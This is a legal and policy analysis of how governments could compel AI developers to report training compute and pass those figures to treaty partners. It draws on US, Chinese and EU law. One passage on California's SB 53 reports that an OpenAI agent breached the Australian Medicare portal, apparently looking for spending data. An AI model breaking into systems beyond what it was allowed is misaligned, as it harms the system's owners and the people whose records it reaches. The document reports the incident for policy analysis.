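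But those questions were about competition, which is the FTC's job. The agency would have trouble justifying a request for data on a cluster's utilisation for a security treaty. Developers would also worry that information they gave for the treaty might be used in a competition case against them. Congress anticipated a similar fear among chemical companies when it barred environmental and workplace regulators from inspection teams.

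### What the states collect

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing in American law to a routine reporting requirement for AI developers. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. They must also publish their safety frameworks, and can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

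The quarterly summaries cover risks and contain no definite information about chips or training compute. They would help a commission only if the agreement covered developers' internal use of their models. Most proposals have a gap there because outsiders can't see internal use.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include the theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model if someone is hurt, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The OpenAI agent that breached the Australian Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, since nobody was injured and the agent was apparently looking for spending data.

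New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they learn of it or have good reason to believe it happened. This settles when the 72 hours begin, a question the Medicare case raised, but a company can still delay reporting by being slow to discover incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law, SB 315, also requires reports to the state.

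A US state can't declare anything to China, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. It could pass reports to the federal government, and SB 53 lets California officials do this with incident reports after weighing the risk to trade secrets. But this depends on cooperation between state and federal governments, which have been fighting over state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court. If the challenges succeeded, the federal government would lose a source of data that it has not replaced.

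### Voluntary reports

Much of what the federal government knows about new models comes from companies that cooperate voluntarily, including developers that let CAISI test their models. Ball and Frazier propose to build on this with a testing period of two or three weeks before a model's general release. If CAISI found that a model could break into important computer systems, it would warn the federal cybersecurity agency, which could fund help for state governments, companies and others at risk.

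Ball and Frazier expect developers to agree because a company that skipped the test and then saw criminals use its model would face public anger, and its refusal might push Congress to make tests compulsory. That reasoning is plausible for tests that help Americans defend themselves, but less convincing for a treaty, where a company would be helping its government explain the company's work to a foreign rival's government. Ball and Frazier also warn that developers will stop cooperating if they think the information leaks.

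On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press, but it has no legal force. The auditor may be the most useful part for a treaty. If auditors recorded training compute in a standard way, a later law could require companies to hand over those existing records. The accord does not oblige any company to give its audit to another state.

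Two existing laws could make voluntary reports somewhat more reliable. Knowingly lying to the federal government about a material fact is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even when the company had no duty to answer. A developer that is free to withhold its chip count would therefore still risk prosecution if it made one up. The DPA also lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies and protects participants from some competition claims. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government used such an agreement to coordinate deliveries of medical supplies. AI developers could use one to agree on a common method for counting compute. This power doesn't expire with the rest of the Act.

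Any voluntary system is weak because a company can leave. Suppose six developers report and a seventh, with a cluster as large as theirs, refuses. The American commissioner could give China figures for only the six. If the agreement required the declaration to include every large run, the United States would be in breach even though no American company had broken American law.

### Why signing a treaty would not bind a company

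The same gap would remain after the United States signed and approved an ordinary treaty. A treaty binds the state, but American courts enforce it against people and companies only if it is *self-executing*, meaning its makers intended it to work as domestic law without further legislation.

The leading case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. The International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans, and President George W. Bush instructed the state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the international ruling was binding on the United States but was not domestic law, and that the president could not make it domestic law by himself.

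The same rule would apply to an AI treaty that requires quarterly declarations. If the president sent developers a form and one refused to complete it, the government could sue, but it would lose unless the treaty itself or another law created a duty that courts could enforce. Without such a duty, China could rightly complain in the commission that the United States had violated the treaty, but the developer would have no legal duty to provide the data.

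Negotiators could try to write a self-executing treaty that addressed developers directly, but the Senate often attaches a declaration that a treaty is not self-executing. Lawyers also generally agree that a treaty cannot create a crime or appropriate public money without an act of Congress. So even a self-executing treaty might require developers to report without providing criminal penalties for those who didn't or funding for the office that read the reports.

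Executive agreements are quicker, because the president can conclude some of them without a two-thirds Senate vote. But they give him little additional power over companies. If he relied on section 705 to carry one out, he would still have to show that the reports served the DPA's purposes.

Congress can supply the missing power by passing an implementing statute, as it did for chemical weapons in 1998. Its authority to do so is well established. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld a law that protected migratory birds because it implemented a treaty with Britain, which was acting for Canada. Lower courts had struck down an earlier law on the same subject, passed without a treaty, as beyond the powers of Congress. An AI statute would probably not need a treaty to be constitutional, since Congress can regulate interstate commerce and the developers sell their models nationwide.

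*Bond v. United States* (2014) shows that a law's wording still matters. Bond put irritating chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning of the friend's affair with her husband. Prosecutors charged her under the 1998 chemical weapons Act, which defined chemical weapons broadly enough to cover almost any poisonous substance. The Supreme Court threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the Act to cover a local assault. The Court left *Missouri v. Holland* standing, although three justices wanted to restrict Congress's treaty powers. A law requiring "AI companies" to disclose "relevant information" would invite a similar challenge, so it would be much safer to name the threshold, the figures and the deadline.

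For the quarterly report in this example, a statute could settle most of the disputes about the DPA:

- It would make treaty verification a lawful purpose, so officials would not have to present the report as an industry study.
- It could last as long as the treaty and require an act of Congress to end it.
- It could place duties on cloud providers and chip owners too, so that the government had something to compare with the developer's account.
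- It could set penalties that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would take seriously.

Congress would also have to pass the statute on time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the implementing Act until October 1998, and the Commerce Department didn't issue its detailed rules until the end of 1999. American companies therefore began their declarations about three years late. The treaty survived the delay partly because many other countries were declaring their plants. In an agreement between two rivals, China would be unlikely to open its own records for three years while it waited for American companies to start. The Senate could avoid the problem by refusing to let the treaty take effect until the statute was in place.

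The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government most of the domestic powers it needs. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme and to provide information on request, possibly including code, training data and weights. A developer that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill has no provision for sharing this information with a treaty partner. Like H.R. 7688, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced.

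## What limits US power to take company data and pass it to another state?

A new statute could give officials every power that the DPA lacks and still run into trouble in court, because the Constitution limits how the government may treat a company's secrets. Those limits apply separately to two acts: taking the data from a developer, and later giving some of it to a foreign delegation. A developer might have no good objection to the first and a strong one to the second. (Most companies send the tax office their accounts without much fuss, but they would object if the tax office showed them to a competitor.)

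### Searching a company

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches covers business premises as well as homes. In 1975 Bill Barlow refused to let a workplace safety inspector into the back rooms of his electrical and plumbing business because nobody had complained about him. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court agreed that the inspector needed a warrant, but made one easy to get. The agency didn't have to suspect Barlow of anything as long as it had picked his business under a neutral plan. It could also get the warrant without telling him, so the inspection could still be a surprise.

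An AI inspection could easily pass this test. A plan to inspect two declared data centres chosen at random each quarter would be neutral, and the 1998 chemical weapons Act already provides for warrants of this kind.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) concerned an exception to the warrant requirement for "closely regulated" industries. Police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search because the state supervised junkyards so closely that their owners could expect little privacy. For the exception to apply, the government needed a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise searches had to be necessary for that purpose, and the law had to make them regular and limited enough to replace a warrant.

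The most recent of the main cases is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to keep records of their guests and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused could go to jail for six months. The Court struck down the requirement to show the records, by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. Officers could provide that chance by using a subpoena, often a simple form that requires no evidence of wrongdoing. An officer who suspected that the owner would alter the records could guard them until the hearing. Google filed a brief on the hotels' side.

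The rule about guarding records would be useful in a data centre, because officials could order a developer to preserve its logs while a judge considered its objection.

Section 705 of the DPA is mostly consistent with these cases, because a court decides any dispute over a subpoena. But the section also allows inspections without mentioning a warrant. An official who demanded immediate entry under threat of prosecution would deny the company a chance to go to court first, which was Los Angeles's mistake.

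### Is AI a closely regulated industry?

If AI development were a closely regulated industry, inspectors might be able to enter a data centre without a warrant. In *Patel*, the U.S. Supreme Court counted only four such industries that it had recognised in 45 years: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI developers have no comparable history of inspection. Ordinary duties such as holding a business licence don't count, because nearly every company has them. Los Angeles did not argue that its hotel ordinance could itself make hotels closely regulated, and the majority called this restraint wise. A statute carrying out a treaty probably couldn't, by itself, make AI development closely regulated and so exempt its own inspections from the warrant requirement.

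The government's best argument would be that training the largest AI models poses a clear and significant risk to the public, which it could fairly claim if it had just signed a treaty about the risks of AI. The Court rejected the comparison with hotels partly because running one poses no such inherent risk. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court also warned against looking only at how long the government had regulated an industry, since a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power could then never qualify. But nuclear plants needed federal licences from the start, whereas AI has a few state reporting laws and voluntary federal testing.

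Lower courts have been more favourable to inspectors, though not always. Kansas required people with an animal licence to open their premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. A trial judge dismissed a challenge to the inspections, but the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the case back for a proper decision on whether the business was closely regulated. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the factors include the history of warrantless inspections, how extensive the rules are and whether other places have similar ones. The first two would weigh against treating AI as closely regulated, while the third would become somewhat more favourable to that treatment as more states copy California.

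Another appeals court accepted continuous GPS tracking of lobster boats in Maine. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson*, which supports the lobstermen's request for a Supreme Court hearing, warns that any agency could now copy the scheme indefinitely and without involving a judge. Cato is arguing for one side, but its warning is directly relevant to proposals to monitor chips around the clock, because a permanent meter on a cluster is closer to the boat's tracker than to an inspector's occasional visit.

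Congress would be wise not to depend on the exception. Few companies train the largest models, so the government would need only a few warrants a year and could ask a judge for them with little effort.

### Forms and cloud records

A written report raises fewer legal difficulties than a visit. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand reports from salt producers to check that they were obeying an earlier order. Such a demand is lawful if the agency has the authority to make it, the request is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. A form covering chips, dates and total compute would meet this test if a statute authorised it, but a demand for "all records about model capabilities" might fail.

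Officials could also seek records from a developer's cloud provider. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* explains the third-party doctrine, under which people lose much of their protection for records they share with a business. In the leading case, from 1976, a bank customer could not object when the government obtained his records from the bank. A developer that rents chips from a cloud provider would therefore have trouble blocking a demand for the provider's billing records, although the provider could object on its own behalf, as the hotels did.

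In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine for phone location records. A company's chip-hours don't reveal a person's private life as those records do, but users' conversations with a chatbot can. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) examines a similar problem with Uber and Airbnb, where regulating the companies gives the government more and more data about individuals. A compute report can avoid this problem by leaving out users' data.

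### Can a developer refuse to speak?

A compulsory report also makes a company say something, and the First Amendment protects the right to stay silent. Courts use three main tests for laws of this kind:

- *Strict scrutiny* is the usual test when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and Lawfare, a legal affairs site, notes that laws rarely survive it.
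- *Intermediate scrutiny*, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The government needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly serve it without going much further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from 1985, is the easiest for the government. It covers purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's goods or services, such as a lawyer's duty to mention in advertisements that a client may have to pay costs.

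The first big AI case on this subject concerns California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish a general summary of their models' training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the law compelled its speech and took its trade secrets. In early March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reports that he treated the summaries as commercial speech, thought the *Central Hudson* test fit better than the *Zauderer* test, and found the law likely to pass it. He reasoned that customers were entitled to consider the information when choosing a model.

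xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found no published ruling as of 28 November.

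Unlike the disclosures AB 2013 requires, a treaty report would go to officials in confidence. That could help the government, because the company wouldn't have to tell the public anything. But the report also couldn't help customers choose a model, so a developer could argue that the weaker protection for commercial speech doesn't apply. The drug-price decision helps the government on this point, because the Oregon law in that case requires manufacturers to report to a state agency.

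Requiring companies to give opinions is legally riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two California laws on online platforms. One made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech. The other made companies assess how their products might expose children to harmful material, and the court objected even though the state would have kept those reports confidential. Requiring a chip count is much safer than requiring an essay on whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Safety test results fall in between because a score is a fact, but what it implies is a matter of judgment.

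### The pesticide case

*Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1984, is the main case on what the government may do with data once a developer has lawfully handed it over. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides, and it had to send this data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell the products. A change in the law let the EPA disclose much of the data and use it when considering competitors' products.

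The Court held that a trade secret can be property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, so disclosing a secret can create a right to compensation. Whether it does depends largely on what the company could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. The law had changed twice, which left Monsanto with three sets of rights. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

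| Promise at the time of submission | Monsanto's data | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | Before 22 October 1972: disclosure is not a taking | A developer emails its chip count to officials with no agreement about secrecy |
| Secrecy | 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978: disclosure may be a taking | A developer shares its utilisation under a written promise that the figure will stay inside the US government |
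| Secrecy with stated exceptions | From 1 October 1978: disclosure within the exceptions is not a taking | A developer reports under a law that names the foreign commission as a recipient |

Justice O'Connor dissented on the first period. She thought that making even the oldest data public would be a taking.

If a developer reported in 2026, under a promise of secrecy, that its cluster ran at 40% utilisation, the United States might sign a treaty in 2029 and want to show the figure to Chinese delegates. If the promise ruled out sharing with foreign governments, the developer is in the same position as Monsanto was in the middle period and has a good claim. Congress can't remove the claim by changing the law in 2029, because the company relied on the promise when it reported the figure.

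The government would answer that sharing data in a confidential meeting isn't publication, so the secret still exists. That argument may succeed for one figure in a sealed file, but it is less convincing when the other delegation's government supports the developer's main competitors.

The developer would probably get money rather than an order to stop. The Supreme Court told Monsanto that it couldn't block a taking for public use if it could sue for compensation afterwards. So the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for such a disclosure but doesn't prevent it. The compensation could be very high, however, and a court can't undo the disclosure once a foreign delegate has read the data.

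A developer would also have to identify its secret. Bernal found xAI's claim unlikely to succeed as written. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, quotes his criticism of the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading, though he accepted that details of a dataset could in theory be trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, which made it harder for xAI to argue that compliance would destroy anything valuable. Similarly, a developer could hardly call its total compute a secret if its rivals published theirs.

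AB 2013 also covers models released since January 2022, more than two years before California passed it. Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen a claim, because companies developed the information without knowing they would have to disclose it. A treaty statute would be safer if it covered only training runs that began after it took effect.

Even advance notice might not be enough. The Court accepted the disclosure of Monsanto's later data partly because the company received permission to sell pesticides, a hazardous product, in return. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a government claim to part of farmers' raisin crops, it refused to treat the right to sell an ordinary product as a similar benefit. Developers would argue that their models are ordinary products, and the government would argue that they are hazardous.

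### The secrecy laws

Three sets of rules protect company data once the government has it, and all of them have gaps.

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's secrets unless the law authorises it. The penalties are a fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act bars an official from passing a file to China on his own initiative, but a statute can authorise the same disclosure. In *Monsanto* the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Act is "not a guarantee of confidentiality" to companies that submit data. A company cannot sue under the Act directly, but *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) lets it ask a court to set aside an agency decision that would violate the Act. A developer that learned of a planned disclosure in time might therefore be able to stop it. A disclosure under an executive agreement with no statute behind it would be especially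 open to this challenge.

The Freedom of Information Act could require the government to release company data, because anyone, including a foreign company, can use it to request federal records. A developer's report could fall under the exemptions for properly classified information, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information, or for material that another statute protects. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court applied the commercial exemption to information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A requester might argue that figures already shared with China no longer qualify. The safest answer is a specific exemption in the statute that implements the treaty. For such an exemption to be valid, a statute enacted since 2009 must cite the relevant paragraph of the Freedom of Information Act.

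The DPA's own secrecy clause, section 705(d), bars officials from publishing or disclosing a company's information if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers the information confidential. An official who wilfully violates it faces up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. But the clause doesn't apply if the president decides that withholding the information "is contrary to the interest of the national defense".

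The president's lawyers could argue that national defence requires giving an American company's data to China, because China will stop declaring its own training runs if the United States withholds its figures, and American security depends on knowing about those runs. Judges tend to defer to presidents on such questions. A developer would also have trouble suing if the president made the decision personally, because the law normally used to challenge agency decisions doesn't cover him.

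The exception also weakens any claim for compensation. A developer that reports under section 705 gets a promise with a known condition, so its position looks more like Monsanto's in the last period of that case than in the middle one. The developer could answer that nobody reading a 1950 law on military production would expect the condition to cover disclosure to a rival power. No court has tested either reading.

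Section 705(d) doesn't require the president to warn the company, hear its objections or limit what the recipient does with the data. According to the amendment history in the U.S. Code, the section had a stricter rule from 1953 to 1992 that kept unpublished records of the Korean War price controllers even from most other federal agencies, though the president could override that rule as well.

### When an answer is an export

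American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. An official who explains controlled technology to a Chinese delegate in Geneva is exporting it. The same explanation given in Washington counts as an export to China, known as a *deemed export*. Letting a foreign visitor look closely at equipment can also count as an export.

This limit applies only to controlled technology, roughly meaning information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a restricted item. A compute total such as 3 × 10^26 FLOP would hardly qualify. But the delegates might ask how fast the chips really are, and a developer such as Google, which designs its own AI chips, might be unable to answer fully without describing technology that needs an export licence for China.

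eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the online text of the relevant export rule, contains several exceptions to the licence requirement. One covers exports by federal agencies for a programme with a foreign government, if the law authorises the programme and the president controls it by other means. A US commissioner could probably rely on it. But it does not permit a disclosure that another statute forbids, so the Trade Secrets Act would still apply. It extends to technical staff who work for the agency under contract, provided that they are in a government facility or under a federal employee's direct supervision. A developer's engineer who came along as a volunteer would need other permission.

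The chemical weapons exception, written for inspectors, covers controlled technology they acquire at a site by looking at equipment or talking to people, provided business information stays strictly protected. It doesn't cover samples they collect in the United States. The nuclear exception in the same rule is less useful as a model because it covers equipment and software for the international inspectorates but not technology.

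An AI version of the chemical exception would need more changes than replacing "OPCW" with "China". The chemical exception lets inspectors who gained knowledge and experience in the United States use it abroad. This makes sense for international officials who may visit a German plant the following month. In an AI agreement, the same words could allow a Chinese delegate to advise a Chinese developer using what he had learnt about an American cluster.

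An AI exception would therefore have to name the delegates or offices that may receive the information and limit its use to checking compliance. It would have to list the permitted subjects, such as the chips and dates of a declared run, and exclude model weights, training code and chip designs. It should apply to speech, documents and visits, in the United States and abroad, and state when company staff may speak. It would also have to address the eCFR's general restrictions, which override licence exceptions for some sensitive items. The Commerce Department could write all this as a regulation, but a later administration could withdraw it just as easily.

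### Clauses for a statute

To survive both steps, a statute should:

- let a company take its objections to a judge before it faces a penalty, and require it to preserve its records in the meantime;
- ask for specified facts about training runs that begin after the law takes effect, and avoid questions that call for opinions;
- tell companies before their first report which figures will go abroad, who will receive them and what the recipients may do with them;
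- keep data from earlier, confidential reports out of the declarations unless the company agrees or the government pays compensation;
- authorise the listed disclosures under the Trade Secrets Act and exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act;
- replace the DPA's open-ended override with notice to the company and a chance to object;
- create a matching export exception that a new administration can't withdraw by itself.

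## What could China, the EU and the UK demand from their developers?

If Congress passed a statute with all those clauses and American developers began to file the quarterly report on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the US commissioner would expect the same figures from China, and from the European Union and Britain if they joined. None of the three has a law that requires exactly this report. China could probably get the figures anyway, the EU already has a right to many of them, and Britain would mostly have to ask developers for them.

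### What Chinese regulators can collect

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services of 2023. Under Article 17, companies offering services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must apply to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, for a security assessment and file details of their algorithms (Library of Congress, 2023). Almost any chatbot open to the public could fit that description.

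The assessment largely covers the model's outputs. Under the technical standard behind it, a developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable. The developer must also check 4,000 samples of its training data by hand. Many of the listed risks are political, such as inciting subversion. The results would give a commission very little information about the cluster that trained the model, though they would show a good deal about how it answers questions on topics such as Tiananmen.

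Inspectors can ask for more under Article 19. Developers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data and how their algorithms work, and must provide "necessary technical, data, and other support and assistance", according to a translation on CYRILLA, a database of internet laws. The article doesn't mention chips or FLOP, but that wording is broad enough to cover a question about them.

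The bigger gap is that the Measures apply only to services for the public in China. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, use it only for its own research and never file anything under these rules. That may change, because China is preparing standards for AI from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, found no timetable for them.

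China's security laws already let the state demand technical help and data from companies. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 requires network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical help. The Data Security Law of 2021 lets the same agencies obtain data to protect national security or investigate crime, and requires companies to cooperate. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 adds a general duty to support intelligence work.

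These laws set some limits, such as the Data Security Law's requirement that agencies first go through a strict approval procedure. But a Chinese developer would have little chance of stopping a demand it thought unlawful, because the courts answer to the Communist Party. The American argument over whether a treaty report is really a study of defence industry would hardly arise, because "national security" would cover the report either way.

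### What stops the data from leaving China

Officials in Beijing could therefore get a developer's figures, but the developer could not give them to the American delegation without permission. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to provide data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body unless the "competent authorities" approve. China Daily's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) has the English text.

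An earlier draft of the ban applied only when a foreign body had asked for the data. The Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, points out that the final version dropped this condition, so a company that volunteers data also needs approval. Clifford Chance's *PRC Data Security Law* (2021) puts the maximum fine at RMB 5 million, roughly $700,000, in addition to other punishments. A large developer could afford that, but the law also allows the authorities to suspend its business in serious cases.

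The article might not apply to a compliance commission, which is neither a court nor a police force. It is less clear whether it would apply if the American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which enforces export controls against Chinese companies. A cautious developer would ask permission, but according to Gibson Dunn (2021), an American law firm, the law does not identify which authority can grant it.

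Article 36 also says that the authorities handle foreign requests under the treaties China has joined. Han Kun, another Chinese law firm, takes this to mean that approval is needed only where no treaty, intergovernmental agreement or reciprocity applies. This reading is generous because the ban on unapproved transfers contains no such exception. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute by naming the facts that China would declare and the office that would send them.

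The central leadership, rather than a regulator, would then make the decision. The State Council, China's cabinet, handles most treaty business. If an agreement differs from an existing law, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passed the Data Security Law, must ratify it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is China's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention and has dealt with hundreds of international inspections. It or the CAC would be an obvious choice for the same role in an AI agreement, although the security ministries would surely want a say.

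China's state secrets law could still block a declaration, because officials have wide discretion over what to classify. Xue Feng, an American geologist, helped his employer buy a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. The authorities classified it as secret after the sale, and in 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison. An engineer at a Chinese developer could reasonably fear the same punishment for disclosing a utilisation figure, so the government would have to clear each category of data before anyone discussed it in Geneva.

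Export controls are the newest barrier. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that 23 of them are AI technologies, including chip designs and computing clusters. The draft would restrict exports of core technology, such as weights and source code, for models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance. Important data is, roughly, data that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked.

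Exporters had to start registering at once, before the list was final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists the events that trigger registration, such as selling a technology abroad or licensing it to a foreigner. A declaration of chips and dates would involve neither, but the ministry kept the right to add other triggers. Letting foreigners inspect the weights would be much more likely to need clearance.

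The draft exempts open-source technology, and many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. American officials can download such a model and count its parameters without asking anyone. But they can't see the training records, and the company may have a better model that it hasn't published.

### How separate are Chinese developers from the state?

If the US commissioner gives the Chinese delegation an American company's figures, they could reach Alibaba or DeepSeek. The risk depends partly on how close those companies are to the officials who would receive the data.

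Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, finds more explicit ties between government and industry in China than in the West. His main example is a set of safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. A think tank under the industry ministry published the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work on them. A month later, Premier Li Qiang asked DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's annual work report. These ties show regular channels through which information could travel. They don't prove that officials run the companies, since American presidents also invite technology executives to meetings.

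State shareholdings in Chinese developers vary widely. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of its three board seats. Such a "golden share" gives the state far more influence than a 1% stake normally would. The developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, took much larger sums from funds belonging to several Chinese cities. DeepSeek, by contrast, grew on money from the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

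Party organisations are more common but harder to interpret. The Communist Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever at least three members work, and company law requires firms to provide the conditions for the branch's activities. In some private companies the branch mainly runs study sessions and volunteer days, while in others its secretary is a senior manager with the same access to information as other managers. The existence of a branch is therefore weak evidence of access to training records.

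The Chinese state is also a customer of the country's AI developers. Local governments adopted DeepSeek's models within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, and an American official later accused the company of helping the Chinese armed forces. The US government put Zhipu on its trade blacklist over alleged military links, which Zhipu denied. But a city office can install an open model without the developer's help, so procurement alone is weak evidence that the developer exchanges secrets with the state.

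There is good evidence that the Chinese state and Chinese companies are separate actors with different interests. In June 2021 the ride-hailing company Didi sold shares in New York although the CAC had urged it to wait. Days later the regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi, and the following year it fined the company about $1.2 billion. In 2025 the CAC reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for China, though some had planned to order tens of thousands. The government wanted customers for Chinese chips, even if the companies had a faster way to train their models.

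The registration scheme of October 2026 also suggests that officials do not already know what every developer is doing. ChinaTalk interprets it as an attempt to collect better data before the government decides what to license.

Local officials can also side with companies against the central government. Several provinces under-reported pollution in the 2010s to protect their industries. In Linfen, a coal city, the head of the environment bureau went to prison after staff interfered with air monitors about a hundred times in a year. A city that had invested heavily in an AI developer might likewise help it hide a training run that the developer didn't want reported. China's commissioner could then give a false figure without knowing it.

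But these conflicts are poor protection for an American company's data. The Chinese government and its developers can disagree about chips and still both want to know how OpenAI raised its utilisation. Chinese law requires officials who inspect AI services to keep trade secrets, and an official who favoured Alibaba would also harm DeepSeek and Moonshot. These are reasons to doubt that every figure would automatically reach every Chinese developer, but they are too weak to rely on for a valuable secret, because a single official could leak it to a single company.

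### Foreign inspectors in Chinese nuclear plants

China's record with the IAEA's inspectors gives some idea of how a Chinese regulator would treat outsiders. As a state with nuclear weapons, China did not have to accept inspections. Under an agreement that took effect in 1989, it gives the agency a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. The China Atomic Energy Authority deals with the inspectors.

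The hardest case was a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi province that used Russian centrifuges. Russia, China and the IAEA spent several years in the 1990s working out how inspectors could check the plant without learning how the centrifuges worked. The arrangement has lasted for decades and shows that a Chinese authority without real independence from the party can still keep accounts, prepare a site and admit foreign inspectors when both sides have agreed on the procedure beforehand.

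This success covers very little of China's nuclear industry. China decides which facilities go on the list, and the agency has selected only a few of them. The plants also belong to state companies, so the authority never had to obtain records from a private owner who feared competitors.

Voluntary reporting has worked less well. From the late 1990s, China and eight other states told the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium they held. China stopped after reporting its stock for the end of 2016, while it was building plants that could produce much more. An AI agreement that let each party choose which data centres to declare, or whether to report figures for them, could fail in the same way just as the information became important.

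### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the quarterly report. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and training time. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as safety tests and incident reports. This presumption would therefore apply to any model above the 10^26 threshold once it reached the European market.

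*Article 91* lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that isn't enough, *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself. The Commission can ask for the source code or for access through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), and it can appoint outside experts. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

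These powers applied from 2 August 2026. Before that, European officials depended on developers' goodwill. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the European Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described two sets of questions. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, what access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. The law requires an answer, but Euractiv says the Commission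 would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

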